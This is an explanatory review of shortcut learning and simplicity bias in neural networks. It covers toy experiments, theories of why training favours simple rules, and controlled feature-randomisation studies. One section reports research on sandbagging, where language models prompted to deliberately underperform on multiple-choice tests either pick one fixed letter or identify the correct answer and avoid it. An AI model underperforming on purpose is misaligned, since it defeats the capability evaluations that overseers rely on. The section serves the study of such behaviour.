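# Shortcut learning in neural networks: why simple rules win, and what this predicts when a model is given adversarial instructions

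## Shortcuts and intended rules: the basic ideas

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one as a classifier, engineers give it labelled examples. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, and an optimisation procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to reduce this loss. The result is a decision rule that relates inputs to outputs. Nobody writes this rule down, and the training examples rarely determine it, because many different rules would label every example correctly. The network may therefore learn a rule that its engineers did not intend.

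The intended rule is the one that the people who set a task want the network to learn. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails under changed conditions where the intended rule would still work. Researchers call learning such a rule shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects examples from across the field. Image classifiers that recognised cows on grass failed on cows at the beach. A pneumonia detector did well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. A language model beat chance on a test of argument comprehension by detecting the word "not".

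### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues also built a toy dataset that makes the whole process visible. Its 4,000 training images are 200 by 200 pixels, and each contains a single shape, a star in half of them and a moon in the other half. Stars appear only in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. People typically sort these images by shape. The team trained a fully connected network on them, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The network labelled all the training images correctly and did well on new images made the same way. When the team then let stars and moons appear anywhere in the image, accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance.

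The network had learned to label images by where the shapes were. The training data could not have corrected this, because location and shape predicted the label equally well in every image.

Location was an easy rule for this network to learn. A fully connected network has a separate weight for each pixel, so it can classify these images with a single weighted sum, with positive weights in the two star quarters and negative weights in the two moon quarters. The sign of the total gives the answer. Recognising a star anywhere in the image takes a much more complex computation. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the image, which favours recognising shapes wherever they appear. The one that the team trained on the same images averaged its filter responses over all positions before deciding. This discards most of the information about location, so location was a hard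 rule for that network to learn. It scored 100% both in training and on the test with random positions.

*Shortcuts*, an essay for general readers in The Gradient by three of the same authors, says that because both rules are valid solutions in training, there is "no reason to expect" the network to prefer either. This is a weaker claim than saying that networks favor simple rules. The experiment could not support the stronger claim because it used one dataset and two networks and did not measure how simple either rule is.

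### Four classes of rule

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested classes. The widest contains all possible rules, including useless ones. The second contains the training solutions, which label the training examples correctly. Some of these only memorise the examples and fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. The third contains the rules that also pass an in-distribution test, which uses fresh data drawn in the same way as the training data. The narrowest contains the intended solution, which also passes out-of-distribution tests, which use data that differ systematically from the training data. Shortcuts are the rules that pass in-distribution tests but fail out-of-distribution tests.

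Applied to stars and moons, the scheme looks like this:

| Decision rule | Training images | New images of the same kind | Random positions | Random sizes, usual positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Memorised list of training images | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Location | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Number of white pixels | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
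| Shape | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Counting white pixels works because the moons are smaller than the stars. A test that randomizes position would not expose that rule, and a test that randomizes size would not expose reliance on location, so an experimenter has to guess which shortcut to look for. The table also shows that the fully connected network, which scored 51.0%, did not make effective use of shape or pixel count, since either would have raised its score clearly above chance.

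Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". The field also still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) list three definitions in use. One is based on failure out of distribution, as above. Another calls a feature a shortcut if its correlation with the label is not causal, and a third does so if tiny adversarial changes to the input can disrupt the feature. According to Li and colleagues, these definitions share the ideas that shortcuts are easy to learn and that they are wrong for the task.

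If shortcuts are easy by definition, then saying that networks learn them because they are easy explains nothing. The four-class scheme avoids this circularity because it sorts rules only by the tests they pass. Whether a given shortcut is simpler than the intended rule is then a question for experiments.

### The principle of least effort

The 2020 article is more tentative about why networks learn shortcuts so readily than some later citations suggest. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it as a Perspective, a format for synthesis and argument, and it contains no experiment of its own apart from the stars and moons. Its explanation starts from a comparison with the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, the observation that speakers keep the work of communicating low, by saying "plane" for "airplane" or by merging the p and b in "cupboard". The effort depends on the anatomy of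 the speech organs and the speaker's earlier experience of language, not on word length alone.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that how easily a network learns a solution depends on its architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation. Together these make up its inductive bias, the assumptions that make some solutions easier to learn than others. The two networks in the toy example differed in architecture. Training data almost always contain some opportunity for a shortcut, and adding more data rarely removes it. Cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification, leaves little pressure for further learning once the network has one simple predictor that works. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard family of optimisation methods, tends towards simple functions. Large step sizes favour simple patterns that many examples share, while small ones make it easier to learn complex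 patterns and to memorise.

In its conclusion, the 2020 article makes the much stronger claim that networks "always learn the easiest possible solution to a problem". According to the same sentence, researchers still have to work out which solutions are easy. Without an independent measure of ease, the claim cannot be proved wrong, because whatever a network learned would count as the easiest solution available. The body of the article is more cautious. It mentions "a few hypotheses" about why simple solutions come first, and it warns that training method and architecture interact in ways that researchers understand only in simple cases. Theorists have developed mathematical accounts of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones that fit equally well. The article cites some of that work but does not measure simplicity bias itself.

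### Morgan's Canon for machine learning

Geirhos and colleagues also adapt a rule from animal psychology for interpreting results. Under their "Morgan's Canon for machine learning", researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains what it did. The psychologist Lloyd Morgan's original guideline was not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one accounts for it. For example, rats in one maze experiment seemed to navigate by small differences in colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly, but they were smelling the paint. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) retells the story of the horse Clever Hans, who appeared to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof but was responding to cues that his trainer gave unknowingly.

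This is a rule about the burden of proof, not evidence that the simpler process is at work. Applied carelessly, it leads to errors, two of which Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*. Evaluators may take a failed test as proof that a model lacks an ability when an incidental demand of the test caused the failure, much as a nervous student can fail an exam in a subject she knows. They may also dismiss a method because humans do not use it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a network with an unfamiliar but general algorithm for addition can add, whereas a table of memorised sums would not amount to competence. Both warnings matter when evaluating a model that has been told to answer badly.

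### Language models under adversarial instructions

In all the cases so far, training produced the rule. A newer claim is about what a language model does with a prompt after training. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it further on instructions paired with responses, so that it answers a request instead of just continuing the text, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

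Multiple-choice tests are a common way to measure what these models know. MMLU-Pro, for example, consists of graduate-level questions, most with ten options lettered A to J, so blind guessing scores about 10%. Experimenters often use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable token. This removes random variation from its answers.

Sandbagging means deliberately scoring below one's ability on a test, which is a concern for anyone who uses tests to find out whether a model has dangerous skills. In many experiments the model sandbags because the prompt includes an instruction to do so, and Summerfield and colleagues object that such results may show only that models tend to follow instructions. This kind of instruction is called adversarial because it directs the model to act against the usual aim of the task or the wishes of those who deployed the model.

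The independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli has turned the idea of shortcuts into a prediction about these requests. According to Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, a model under an adversarial instruction will take the simplest strategy that complies, unless the instruction makes it unavoidable to engage with the content of the question. The reasoning has three steps:

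1. Training favours simple rules.
2. A trained model has several ways to comply with an adversarial instruction.
3. It picks the cheapest of them.

Only the claim about training comes from the 2020 article, and Cacioli overstates it. Cacioli says Geirhos and colleagues "established" that networks prefer simpler rules even when a more complex, content-aware strategy would serve the objective better. The star-and-moon network is not an example of this, because its location rule worked as well as shape on every training image and did worse only on a test that played no part in training.

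A model told to underperform can comply in several ways. An earlier experiment, reported in *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026), used a prompt instructing the model to "deliberately underperform" and to act like a much weaker model. Cacioli notes that a model could do this by adding noise, favouring certain letters or following the instruction less precisely. Always choosing one letter is a content-blind strategy, since it ignores the question. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a looser version of this strategy in one small model, whose answers clustered on a few letters even after the options were reordered. A model could also work out the correct option and choose a different one. This strategy, called answer avoidance, is content-aware because the response depends on the content of the question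 and its options.

These strategies lead to different scores. A model that always answers E gets about 10% if the correct answers are spread evenly across ten letters. A model that discards its best answer and picks at random from the other nine is correct only if its best answer was wrong and the random pick is right. If the model would normally get 40% right, the probability of this is 0.6 × 1/9, or about 6.7%. If it would normally get 90% right, the probability is about 1.1%, so answer avoidance puts more accurate models further below chance.

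The argument depends mostly on the claim that the model picks the easiest strategy, which the 2020 article does not support. A model's parameters do not change while it answers a prompt, so the loss function and the optimisation procedure, two of the four sources of bias, are no longer acting on it. Their bias towards easy rules can affect the answer only through the trained parameters, and separate evidence is needed to show that training left a general tendency to comply in the easiest way.

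The meaning of "cheapest" is also unclear. It could refer to the strategy that requires the fewest operations, or to the one with the shortest description length, which is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the bits needed to correct its errors. It can't refer to computing time, because a standard language model runs the same prompt through the same layers to produce one letter, whether or not that letter depends on the question. Cacioli measures how evenly the answers spread over the letters and whether correctness varies with the difficulty of the question. These measures can show that a model ignored the content, but not that ignoring it took fewer operations or had a shorter description length.

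The "unless" in the prediction is also a problem because, whenever a model engages with the content, a defender can say afterwards that the instruction left no alternative. Cacioli dealt with this by registering expectations before collecting data. Vague requests to do badly were expected to produce content-blind answers, since almost any letter would satisfy them. A request for the option least likely to be correct was expected to produce content-aware answers, since the model has to rank the options to obey it. The results supported only part of this. For a two-stage instruction to identify the correct answer and then avoid it, Cacioli registered content-aware answering as the expectation but also registered, in a separate hypothesis, a possible partial return to the shortcut. That condition was therefore a weak test of the prediction.

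## Theory: why training settles on the simpler rule

Cacioli's argument starts from the premise that training favours simple rules. Theorists have explained this tendency in four main ways. Some count the parameter settings that produce each rule. Others follow the order in which a network learns features, analyse very wide networks as kernel methods, which predict from the similarity between inputs, or compare rules by description length. These explanations define "simple" differently, and each rests on an idealised network or learner.

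### Counting parameter settings

A network's parameters determine the function, or rule, it computes, but many different settings produce the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, study the map from settings to functions. If someone picks the parameters at random, the probability of getting a function is the share of parameter space that produces it. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that this share is exponentially larger for simple functions.

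They tested the idea on a network small enough that its possible functions could be counted. It had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one output, also 0 or 1. The units were ReLUs, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Seven binary inputs make 128 possible input strings, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. In ten billion random draws, some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not happen if all were equally likely. The curve they fitted to the frequencies puts the most common function at about one draw in 89 and implies that probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, meaning a standard compression method can shorten their list of 128 outputs considerably. Other measures of complexity, such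 as the length of the shortest logical expression for the function, gave similar results.

The reasoning behind this comes from algorithmic information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose a function takes up a share P of parameter space. Anyone who knows the network's design can give that function a codeword of about log₂(1/P) bits, so a function with a large share must have a short description. Turned around, this becomes a ceiling on the probability of complex functions:

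P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here a and b depend on the network but not on the function, and in practice K is an approximation, because no program can compute the true value. If a is 1, a function that needs 20 more bits to describe has an upper bound on its probability about a million times lower. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that the argument gives the form of the bias if a map has one, but does not prove that a given map is biased. The evidence that networks are biased therefore comes from the sampling.

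Training does not draw parameters at random, so Valle Pérez and colleagues add the assumption that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) samples close to uniformly from the zero-error region, the set of parameter settings that label every training example correctly. If a shortcut and the intended rule both fit the data, the probability of training arriving at each would then be roughly proportional to its share of that region. Mingard and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, found support for this across a range of architectures and datasets. The probability that SGD reached a given function correlated strongly with the estimated probability that randomly sampled parameters would produce it, given that they fit the training set.

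The assumption does not hold for every way of training. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier many times, varying the scale of its random starting weights. With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, every version fitted more than 99.5% of the training images. Yet test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest, and training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed the gap. If training sampled all the perfect solutions evenly, the starting scale would not affect test accuracy. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, cut the gap to 4.3 percentage points, and a well-tuned version of SGD removed it. The result with tuned SGD is consistent with even sampling, but other processes could also remove the gap.

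### Gradient starvation

Counting leaves out time. Gradient descent learns some features before others, and with cross-entropy loss an early feature can hold back a later one.

The two-class version of cross-entropy, called logistic loss, shows how. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the network output a number f whose sign is its answer. The margin m = y·f is positive when the answer is correct and large when the network is also confident. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope with respect to m is −1/(1 + e^m). Now suppose the output is a weighted sum of an easy feature and a hard one, f = w_easy·x_easy + w_hard·x_hard. Gradient descent then changes the hard feature's weight in proportion to

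y·x_hard × 1/(1 + e^m)

The margin in the last factor depends on the whole output, so the easy feature alone can make it large.

| Margin on the example | Factor 1/(1 + e^m) |
|---|---|
| −2 (confidently wrong) | 0.88 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 |

Once the easy feature has raised the margin from 0 to 5, the network learns the hard feature from that example about 75 times more slowly, even though the hard feature is as informative as before. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) called this effect gradient starvation. In the paper's simplified setting, one feature is present in every example of a class and another only in some, and the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one.

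By this arithmetic alone, starvation only delays learning, because the factor never reaches zero. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proved that the effect can persist at the end of training. They added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and studied the point where the total loss is lowest. If two features differ in strength and the network's structure couples them, strengthening the stronger one further reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof covers two classes, two weakly coupled features and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its parameters.

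Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. A network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between them. When they shifted the crescents slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network relied on horizontal position and ignored vertical position. Its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and the common forms of regularisation did not restore the curved boundary. In their equations, the coupling between features disappears if the penalty applies to the network's outputs instead of its weights.

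Gradient starvation can also help when the stronger feature is the reliable one, because the features it suppresses may be noise that the network would otherwise overfit.

### From saddle to saddle

Training loss often falls in stages, with long plateaus between sudden drops. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025; ICLR 2026) traces the plateaus to saddle points. These are points where the slope of the loss is zero, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

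Small starting weights put a network near the saddle point where all weights are zero. In a two-layer linear network, which has no activation function such as ReLU, the weights then grow exponentially, and fastest along the direction in which inputs and outputs are most strongly correlated. If the weights start at 0.001 and one direction grows twice as fast as another, the slower one has reached only about 0.032 when the faster one reaches 1. The network then relies almost entirely on the faster direction. It approaches another saddle point, which corresponds to the best solution available to a network with a single unit, and the loss stays nearly level until the next direction has grown.

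Zhang and colleagues prove that this arrangement is general. The best solution of a narrow network is also a fixed point of training for any wider network of the same design, and under mild conditions it is a saddle point. These points are connected by paths on which the wide network behaves exactly like a narrower one. "Simple" here means expressible with few units, and the type of unit depends on the architecture: neurons in a fully connected network, filters in a convolutional one, and attention heads in a transformer, the architecture of most language models. The stages have a different cause in a simplified attention layer. There, a head grows faster as its weights get larger, so the head with the largest starting weights pulls far ahead of the others.

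Learning in stages depends on conditions that a real network may not meet. Zhang and colleagues analyse the learning dynamics only for two-layer networks and infinitely small training steps, although they observe similar stages in simulations of some deeper networks. A network with large random starting weights begins far from the special paths, so its loss may fall smoothly. If all the directions in a linear network are equally strong, it learns them together. Networks with the tanh activation function, a smooth S-shaped curve, begin like linear ones but probably do not go on to move from saddle to saddle. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) analysed how these networks escape the first saddle point. Along the best escape route, a single direction dominates the weights of the deeper layers.

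The order of learning does not by itself determine the final rule, because the network moves past the one-unit solution only if that solution makes errors. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) examines where training ends on data of this kind, in which one input coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold. Other coordinates also contain enough information to classify every example, but they need a more complicated boundary, for instance because one class lies in the middle and the other on both sides. The paper proves that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, if its training converges, ends up using only the coordinate with the single threshold. The proof builds on an earlier theorem that such training leads to the function with the largest margin on its worst example. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The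 Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, had already seen the same exclusive reliance on the simpler feature in experiments.

Complexity does not always keep growing until training ends. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved that in networks with small starting weights, the influential neurons soon gather around a few directions, however many neurons there are. They also found that the bias toward simplicity grew stronger late in training on data where the label depends on a combination of two features and neither feature is informative alone. They suggest that the features a network has halfway through training may transfer better to new data than its final features.

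### Kernels and availability

In a very wide network, each weight barely changes during training. Such a network predicts the label of a new input from the labels of the training inputs, and more similar training inputs have more influence. A function called the neural tangent kernel measures this similarity. The kernel has eigenfunctions, which are basic patterns that the network combines to produce its output. Each eigenfunction has an eigenvalue that sets how fast the network learns it.

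In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) object that the "strength" in the theory of gradient starvation mixes predictivity with availability, and they use kernels to separate the two. In their model, each input contains two features. The average value of feature i is +μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other, so a larger μᵢ means higher predictivity. A scaling factor aᵢ represents availability. They then ask how a small change in each factor affects the shape of the learned function. A network without availability bias responds equally to both.

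For a linear network the kernel has only one eigenfunction on these data. Rescaling a feature can make the output larger or smaller but cannot change its shape, so there is no bias. A ReLU network's kernel, in the approximate form that the proof uses, has two eigenfunctions, and rescaling a feature changes their proportions. The responses to the two features first differ in the ninth derivative, and the difference has the sign of

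a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

The network is thus more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of a and μ. If the features are equally predictive, this is the more available one, but a less predictive feature can also have the larger product if its a is large enough. For example, a feature that indicates the correct label 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that does so 80% of the time has μ ≈ 0.84. By the formula, the ReLU network is more sensitive to the 80% feature when that feature's scaling factor a is more than about 1.52 times the other's.

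Hermann and colleagues prove that the bias occurs in a ReLU network with one hidden layer if the network is very wide, examples cluster tightly around their class averages, and the ReLU kernel is approximated by a quadratic. This result is narrower than their claim that the bias is inevitable in such networks. One can also infer little about the size of the bias from a difference in the ninth derivative. Their experiments on finite networks, including deeper ones, do find a clear bias that grows with depth.

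Linear networks can also learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies linear networks on clustered data, where most clusters are large and have a shortcut that agrees with the label. Features that correspond to large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster, and they also keep more influence after training. A cluster's weight in the trained function has size πd/(σ² + πd²), where π is the cluster's share of the data, d is the distance of its centre from zero and σ² is the spread within clusters. In an invented example with d = 1 and σ² = 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. With no spread, both would get a weight of 1, so Lim and colleagues criticise the assumption of tight clusters. Their result doesn't contradict the theorem on availability, because the shortcut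 in their data has an advantage from being common, not from being scaled up.

### Description length and the amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask which rule gives the training labels the shortest description length. If a rule p takes L(p) bits to state, its total cost, averaged over datasets of N examples, is

L(p) + N·KL(p) + a term that is the same for every rule

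KL(p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label using p instead of the true probabilities. An ideal learner picks the rule with the smallest L(p) + N·KL(p).

With little data the first term decides, and a short rule is cheapest even if it predicts poorly. As N grows, the bits spent on correcting its errors add up. The shortcut and the intended rule cost the same when

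L_shortcut + N·KL_shortcut = L_intended + N·KL_intended

Solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = (L_intended − L_shortcut) / (KL_shortcut − KL_intended)

Suppose the shortcut takes 100 bits to state and 0.30 extra bits per example, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and 0.05 extra bits per example. Then N* = 900/0.25 = 3,600. The ideal learner uses the shortcut when it has fewer than 3,600 examples and the intended rule when it has more. N* rises if the intended rule takes more bits to state and falls if the shortcut is less reliable.

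More data is not always better, however. Marty and colleagues consider training data that come from several environments, such as different hospitals. For the pneumonia detector, the intended rule looks only at the lungs, while a more complex rule also adjusts for the hospital's pneumonia rate. On the training hospitals this rule predicts better than the lungs alone, so its KL is lower. At a new hospital the adjustment can be wrong. Suppose that this complex rule costs 3,000 bits and no extra bits per example:

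| Training examples | Shortcut | Intended rule | Complex, unreliable rule | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,050 | 3,000 | Shortcut |
| 3,600 | 1,180 | 1,180 | 3,000 | Shortcut and intended rule tie |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | 1,500 | 3,000 | Intended rule |
| 40,000 | 12,100 | 3,000 | 3,000 | Intended and complex rules tie |
| 100,000 | 30,100 | 6,000 | 3,000 | Complex rule |

In this example, the ideal learner uses the intended rule only between 3,600 and 40,000 examples. Above 40,000, it uses the hospital's rate, because the better predictions outweigh its preference for a shorter rule.

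To apply the theory to a real network, Marty and colleagues measure L(p) by training the network on growing amounts of data and adding up its excess errors on the next examples until it has converged. A rule is simple by this measure if the network needs few examples to learn it. This doesn't make the theory circular, because the team measures each rule separately, on data in which only one feature is informative, and then predicts what the network will do when all the features are present. Such predictions can fail, but they held up in the team's own test on coloured digits.

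The ideal learner is only an analogy for training, because ordinary training loss does not penalise long rules. One possible mechanism is that more parameter settings produce a short rule than a long one. If random parameters produce a rule of length L bits with probability of about 2^(−L), the most probable rule given the data minimises L plus the number of bits needed to encode its errors. Marty and colleagues also assume that each candidate rule uses separate features, which makes the ideal learner switch abruptly between rules, whereas real networks combine features and shift gradually.

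### Two perfect rules, or one that fits worse

In the star-and-moon images, location and shape both predicted the label perfectly, but many shortcuts outside the laboratory predict it less reliably than the intended rule does. The explanations differ in which of these two cases they cover.

| Explanation | What makes a rule or feature simple or easy | If both rules fit perfectly | If the simpler rule fits worse |
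|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Many parameter settings produce it | The simpler rule is more likely | No direct prediction |
| Gradient starvation | It is strong and learned early | The stronger feature suppresses the weaker | Remaining errors keep teaching the weaker feature |
| Saddle-to-saddle dynamics | It needs few units | Learning can stop at the simpler rule | The simpler rule comes first, then a more complex one |
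| Kernel theorem | It is highly available | ReLU networks lean towards the more available feature | The product of availability and μ decides |
| Description length | It takes few bits to state | The shorter rule is cheaper at any N | The shorter rule is cheaper only up to N* |

Of these predictions, only the move from one saddle point to the next and the crossover at N* require one rule to fit worse than the other. When two rules fit equally well, the denominator in the formula for N* is zero and there is no crossover, so more data of the same kind would never shift training away from the shortcut. Gradient starvation is also most severe in this case. If the easy rule instead makes mistakes, the examples it gets wrong have negative margins, and the network learns the hard feature from them at nearly full speed.

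Counting has the opposite limitation, because it compares only rules that make no training errors. A network that relies on an imperfect shortcut can still reach zero error by memorising the exceptions. The comparison is then between the intended rule and the shortcut plus its list of exceptions, which together may be more complex than the intended rule.

These explanations assume different training conditions, so they cannot simply be added together. The kernel theorem and the proof of gradient starvation assume that the weights hardly move. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics usually needs small starting weights that then change a lot. Morwani and colleagues consider this second regime more relevant to practice because a network learns new features from its data only in that regime.

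### Activation functions and optimisers

The two star-and-moon networks showed that which rule is easy depends on the architecture, and the activation function is part of the architecture. *Neural Redshift* (2024) examined networks with random weights and found that ReLU networks keep their bias towards simple functions however large the weights are, while networks with other activation functions do not. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) had already proved that adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias towards functions that give nearly all inputs the same output.

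In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to search for better activation functions. On image tasks, it found functions almost identical to ReLU and its smooth relative GeLU. On tabular data, numerical prediction, some algorithmic problems and cases of shortcut learning, it found functions that favoured more complex solutions and performed better. The usual bias towards simplicity hurt performance on these tasks, and changing the activation function could reduce that bias.

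The same holds for transformers. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the main non-linear functions in a small transformer with curves fitted to one task, then trained the new design from scratch. It learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster than the standard design, but most of these gains did not carry over to other algorithmic tasks. The improvements on ordinary language and computer code were small but transferred better. A rule that is hard for a standard transformer may therefore be easy for a close variant.

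The optimiser also affects the order in which a network learns. Engineers have used Muon, a newer optimiser, to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4. An update to a layer's weights consists of changes along several independent directions, some large and some small, and Muon makes them all about the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon in a linear network. Gradient descent learns the directions one at a time, strongest first, while the simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed and so finishes the weak ones first. The simplified Muon is faster because it avoids the saddle points, but the network's complexity no longer grows gradually.

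Losing that bias does not remove shortcuts. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and lit one extra pixel in each image, whose position identified the digit. The network trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for much longer than the one trained with Muon. On test images where the pixel pointed to a different digit, the SGD network mostly followed the shape, while the Muon network ended up following the pixel more. With a brighter pixel, the Muon network instead did better on images without the pixel. SGD favoured whichever feature was stronger in the data. The dim pixel was the weaker feature, even though it is a very simple cue by most standards, including the number of bits needed to state the rule.

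A second experiment shows a benefit of the bias. Dragutinović and colleagues built a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, joined by a shared middle layer. Every combination of input and output required the same mapping from four numbers to four vectors, but the training data covered only some of the combinations. The network trained with plain SGD learned the shared mapping and gave correct answers for combinations that weren't in the training data. The network trained with the simplified Muon fitted the training data just as well, but it memorised the combinations separately and failed on the new ones.

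## Controlled experiments: two rules that both fit the training data

Experimenters can train ordinary networks, without the idealisations theorists need to prove which rule a network will learn. They plant two features in the training data, either of which can be used to predict the label, and separate the features after training. Because they built the data, they know how reliably each feature predicts the label, which nobody knows for a collection of photographs. If scrambling one feature ruins the network's answers and scrambling the other changes nothing, the answers depended on the first.

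### Randomising one feature at a time

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* uses synthetic data with 50 coordinates, any one of which is enough to label every example. In the simplest coordinate, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. In each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five separate intervals, called slabs. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the fewest linear pieces a classifier needs to make the best use of it. The threshold feature takes one piece, a five-slab feature takes four, and a seven-slab feature takes six.

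To find out which features a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues replace a feature's value in every test example with the value from another example drawn at random. This removes the feature's information about the label and leaves everything else the same. They score the network by how well its outputs separate the two classes, where 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is chance.

| Training data | Score after randomising the simplest feature | Score after randomising all the others |
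|---|---|---|
| One threshold feature, 49 five-slab features | 0.49 to 0.51 | 1.00 |
| One five-slab feature, 49 seven-slab features | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digit joined to a photograph | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.00 |

The first two rows cover fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Together they show that whether a network uses a feature depends on how simple it is relative to the alternatives. Networks ignored five-slab features when a threshold was available, but relied entirely on a five-slab feature when the alternatives had seven slabs.

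The networks could learn the harder features. When the team removed the simplest feature, the same networks reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples. Raising the number of harder features to 249 did not change the networks' simplicity bias. Switching to the tanh activation function, using Adam, or making the starting weights ten times larger or smaller did not change it either. Other researchers have found that such choices do affect simplicity bias, so the gap in difficulty here was probably too large for them to matter.

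In the third dataset, each image has a handwritten digit above a small colour photograph. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. Four standard image classifiers all relied on the digit alone, and they were just as confident when the photograph contradicted it. However, one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy at telling cars from trucks without the digit, so in practice the digit was slightly more predictive as well as simpler.

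In a further experiment, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simplest feature, the threshold feature, so that it could predict only 95% of labels, while 49 seven-slab features could each predict all of them. They trained six fully connected networks, choosing the best of 180 training settings for each. Test accuracy was 94% to 95%, and it fell to 50% when the researchers randomised the threshold feature. Yet the networks labelled 98% to 99.9% of the training examples correctly, so they had memorised most of the examples that the threshold feature mislabelled.

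This result is hard to explain under two of the theories. Under gradient starvation, the examples that the easy feature gets wrong should keep teaching the network the harder feature, but here the network removed those errors by memorising the examples. A description-length account would favour the seven-slab rule, which is almost certainly shorter to write down than a threshold plus a list of some 2,000 exceptions, yet training still found the longer solution.

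### Ease measured before training

Counting linear pieces works for slabs, but it can't be used to compare the simplicity of colour and shape. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used a measure that applies to any feature. They showed images to a network with random weights and trained a single linear layer, called a decoder, to identify a feature from the network's internal activity. The more accurate the decoder is, the easier the feature is for that network. Because this measurement is made before the network itself is trained, it can predict which feature the network will learn.

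Hermann and Lampinen used images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. In two untrained convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. They then trained the networks on images in which two of these features always went together, so that either one gave the correct label. After training, the order was the same. Colour was much easier to decode than shape in the networks trained on that pair, and shape was much easier to decode than texture in those trained on shape and texture. Sometimes the harder feature was even harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network, although it predicted every label.

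When only one feature predicted the label perfectly, however, the networks always strengthened that feature, even if it was texture or shape and a second feature predicted the label imperfectly. They generally weakened the second feature or left it unchanged if it matched the label less than 90% of the time.

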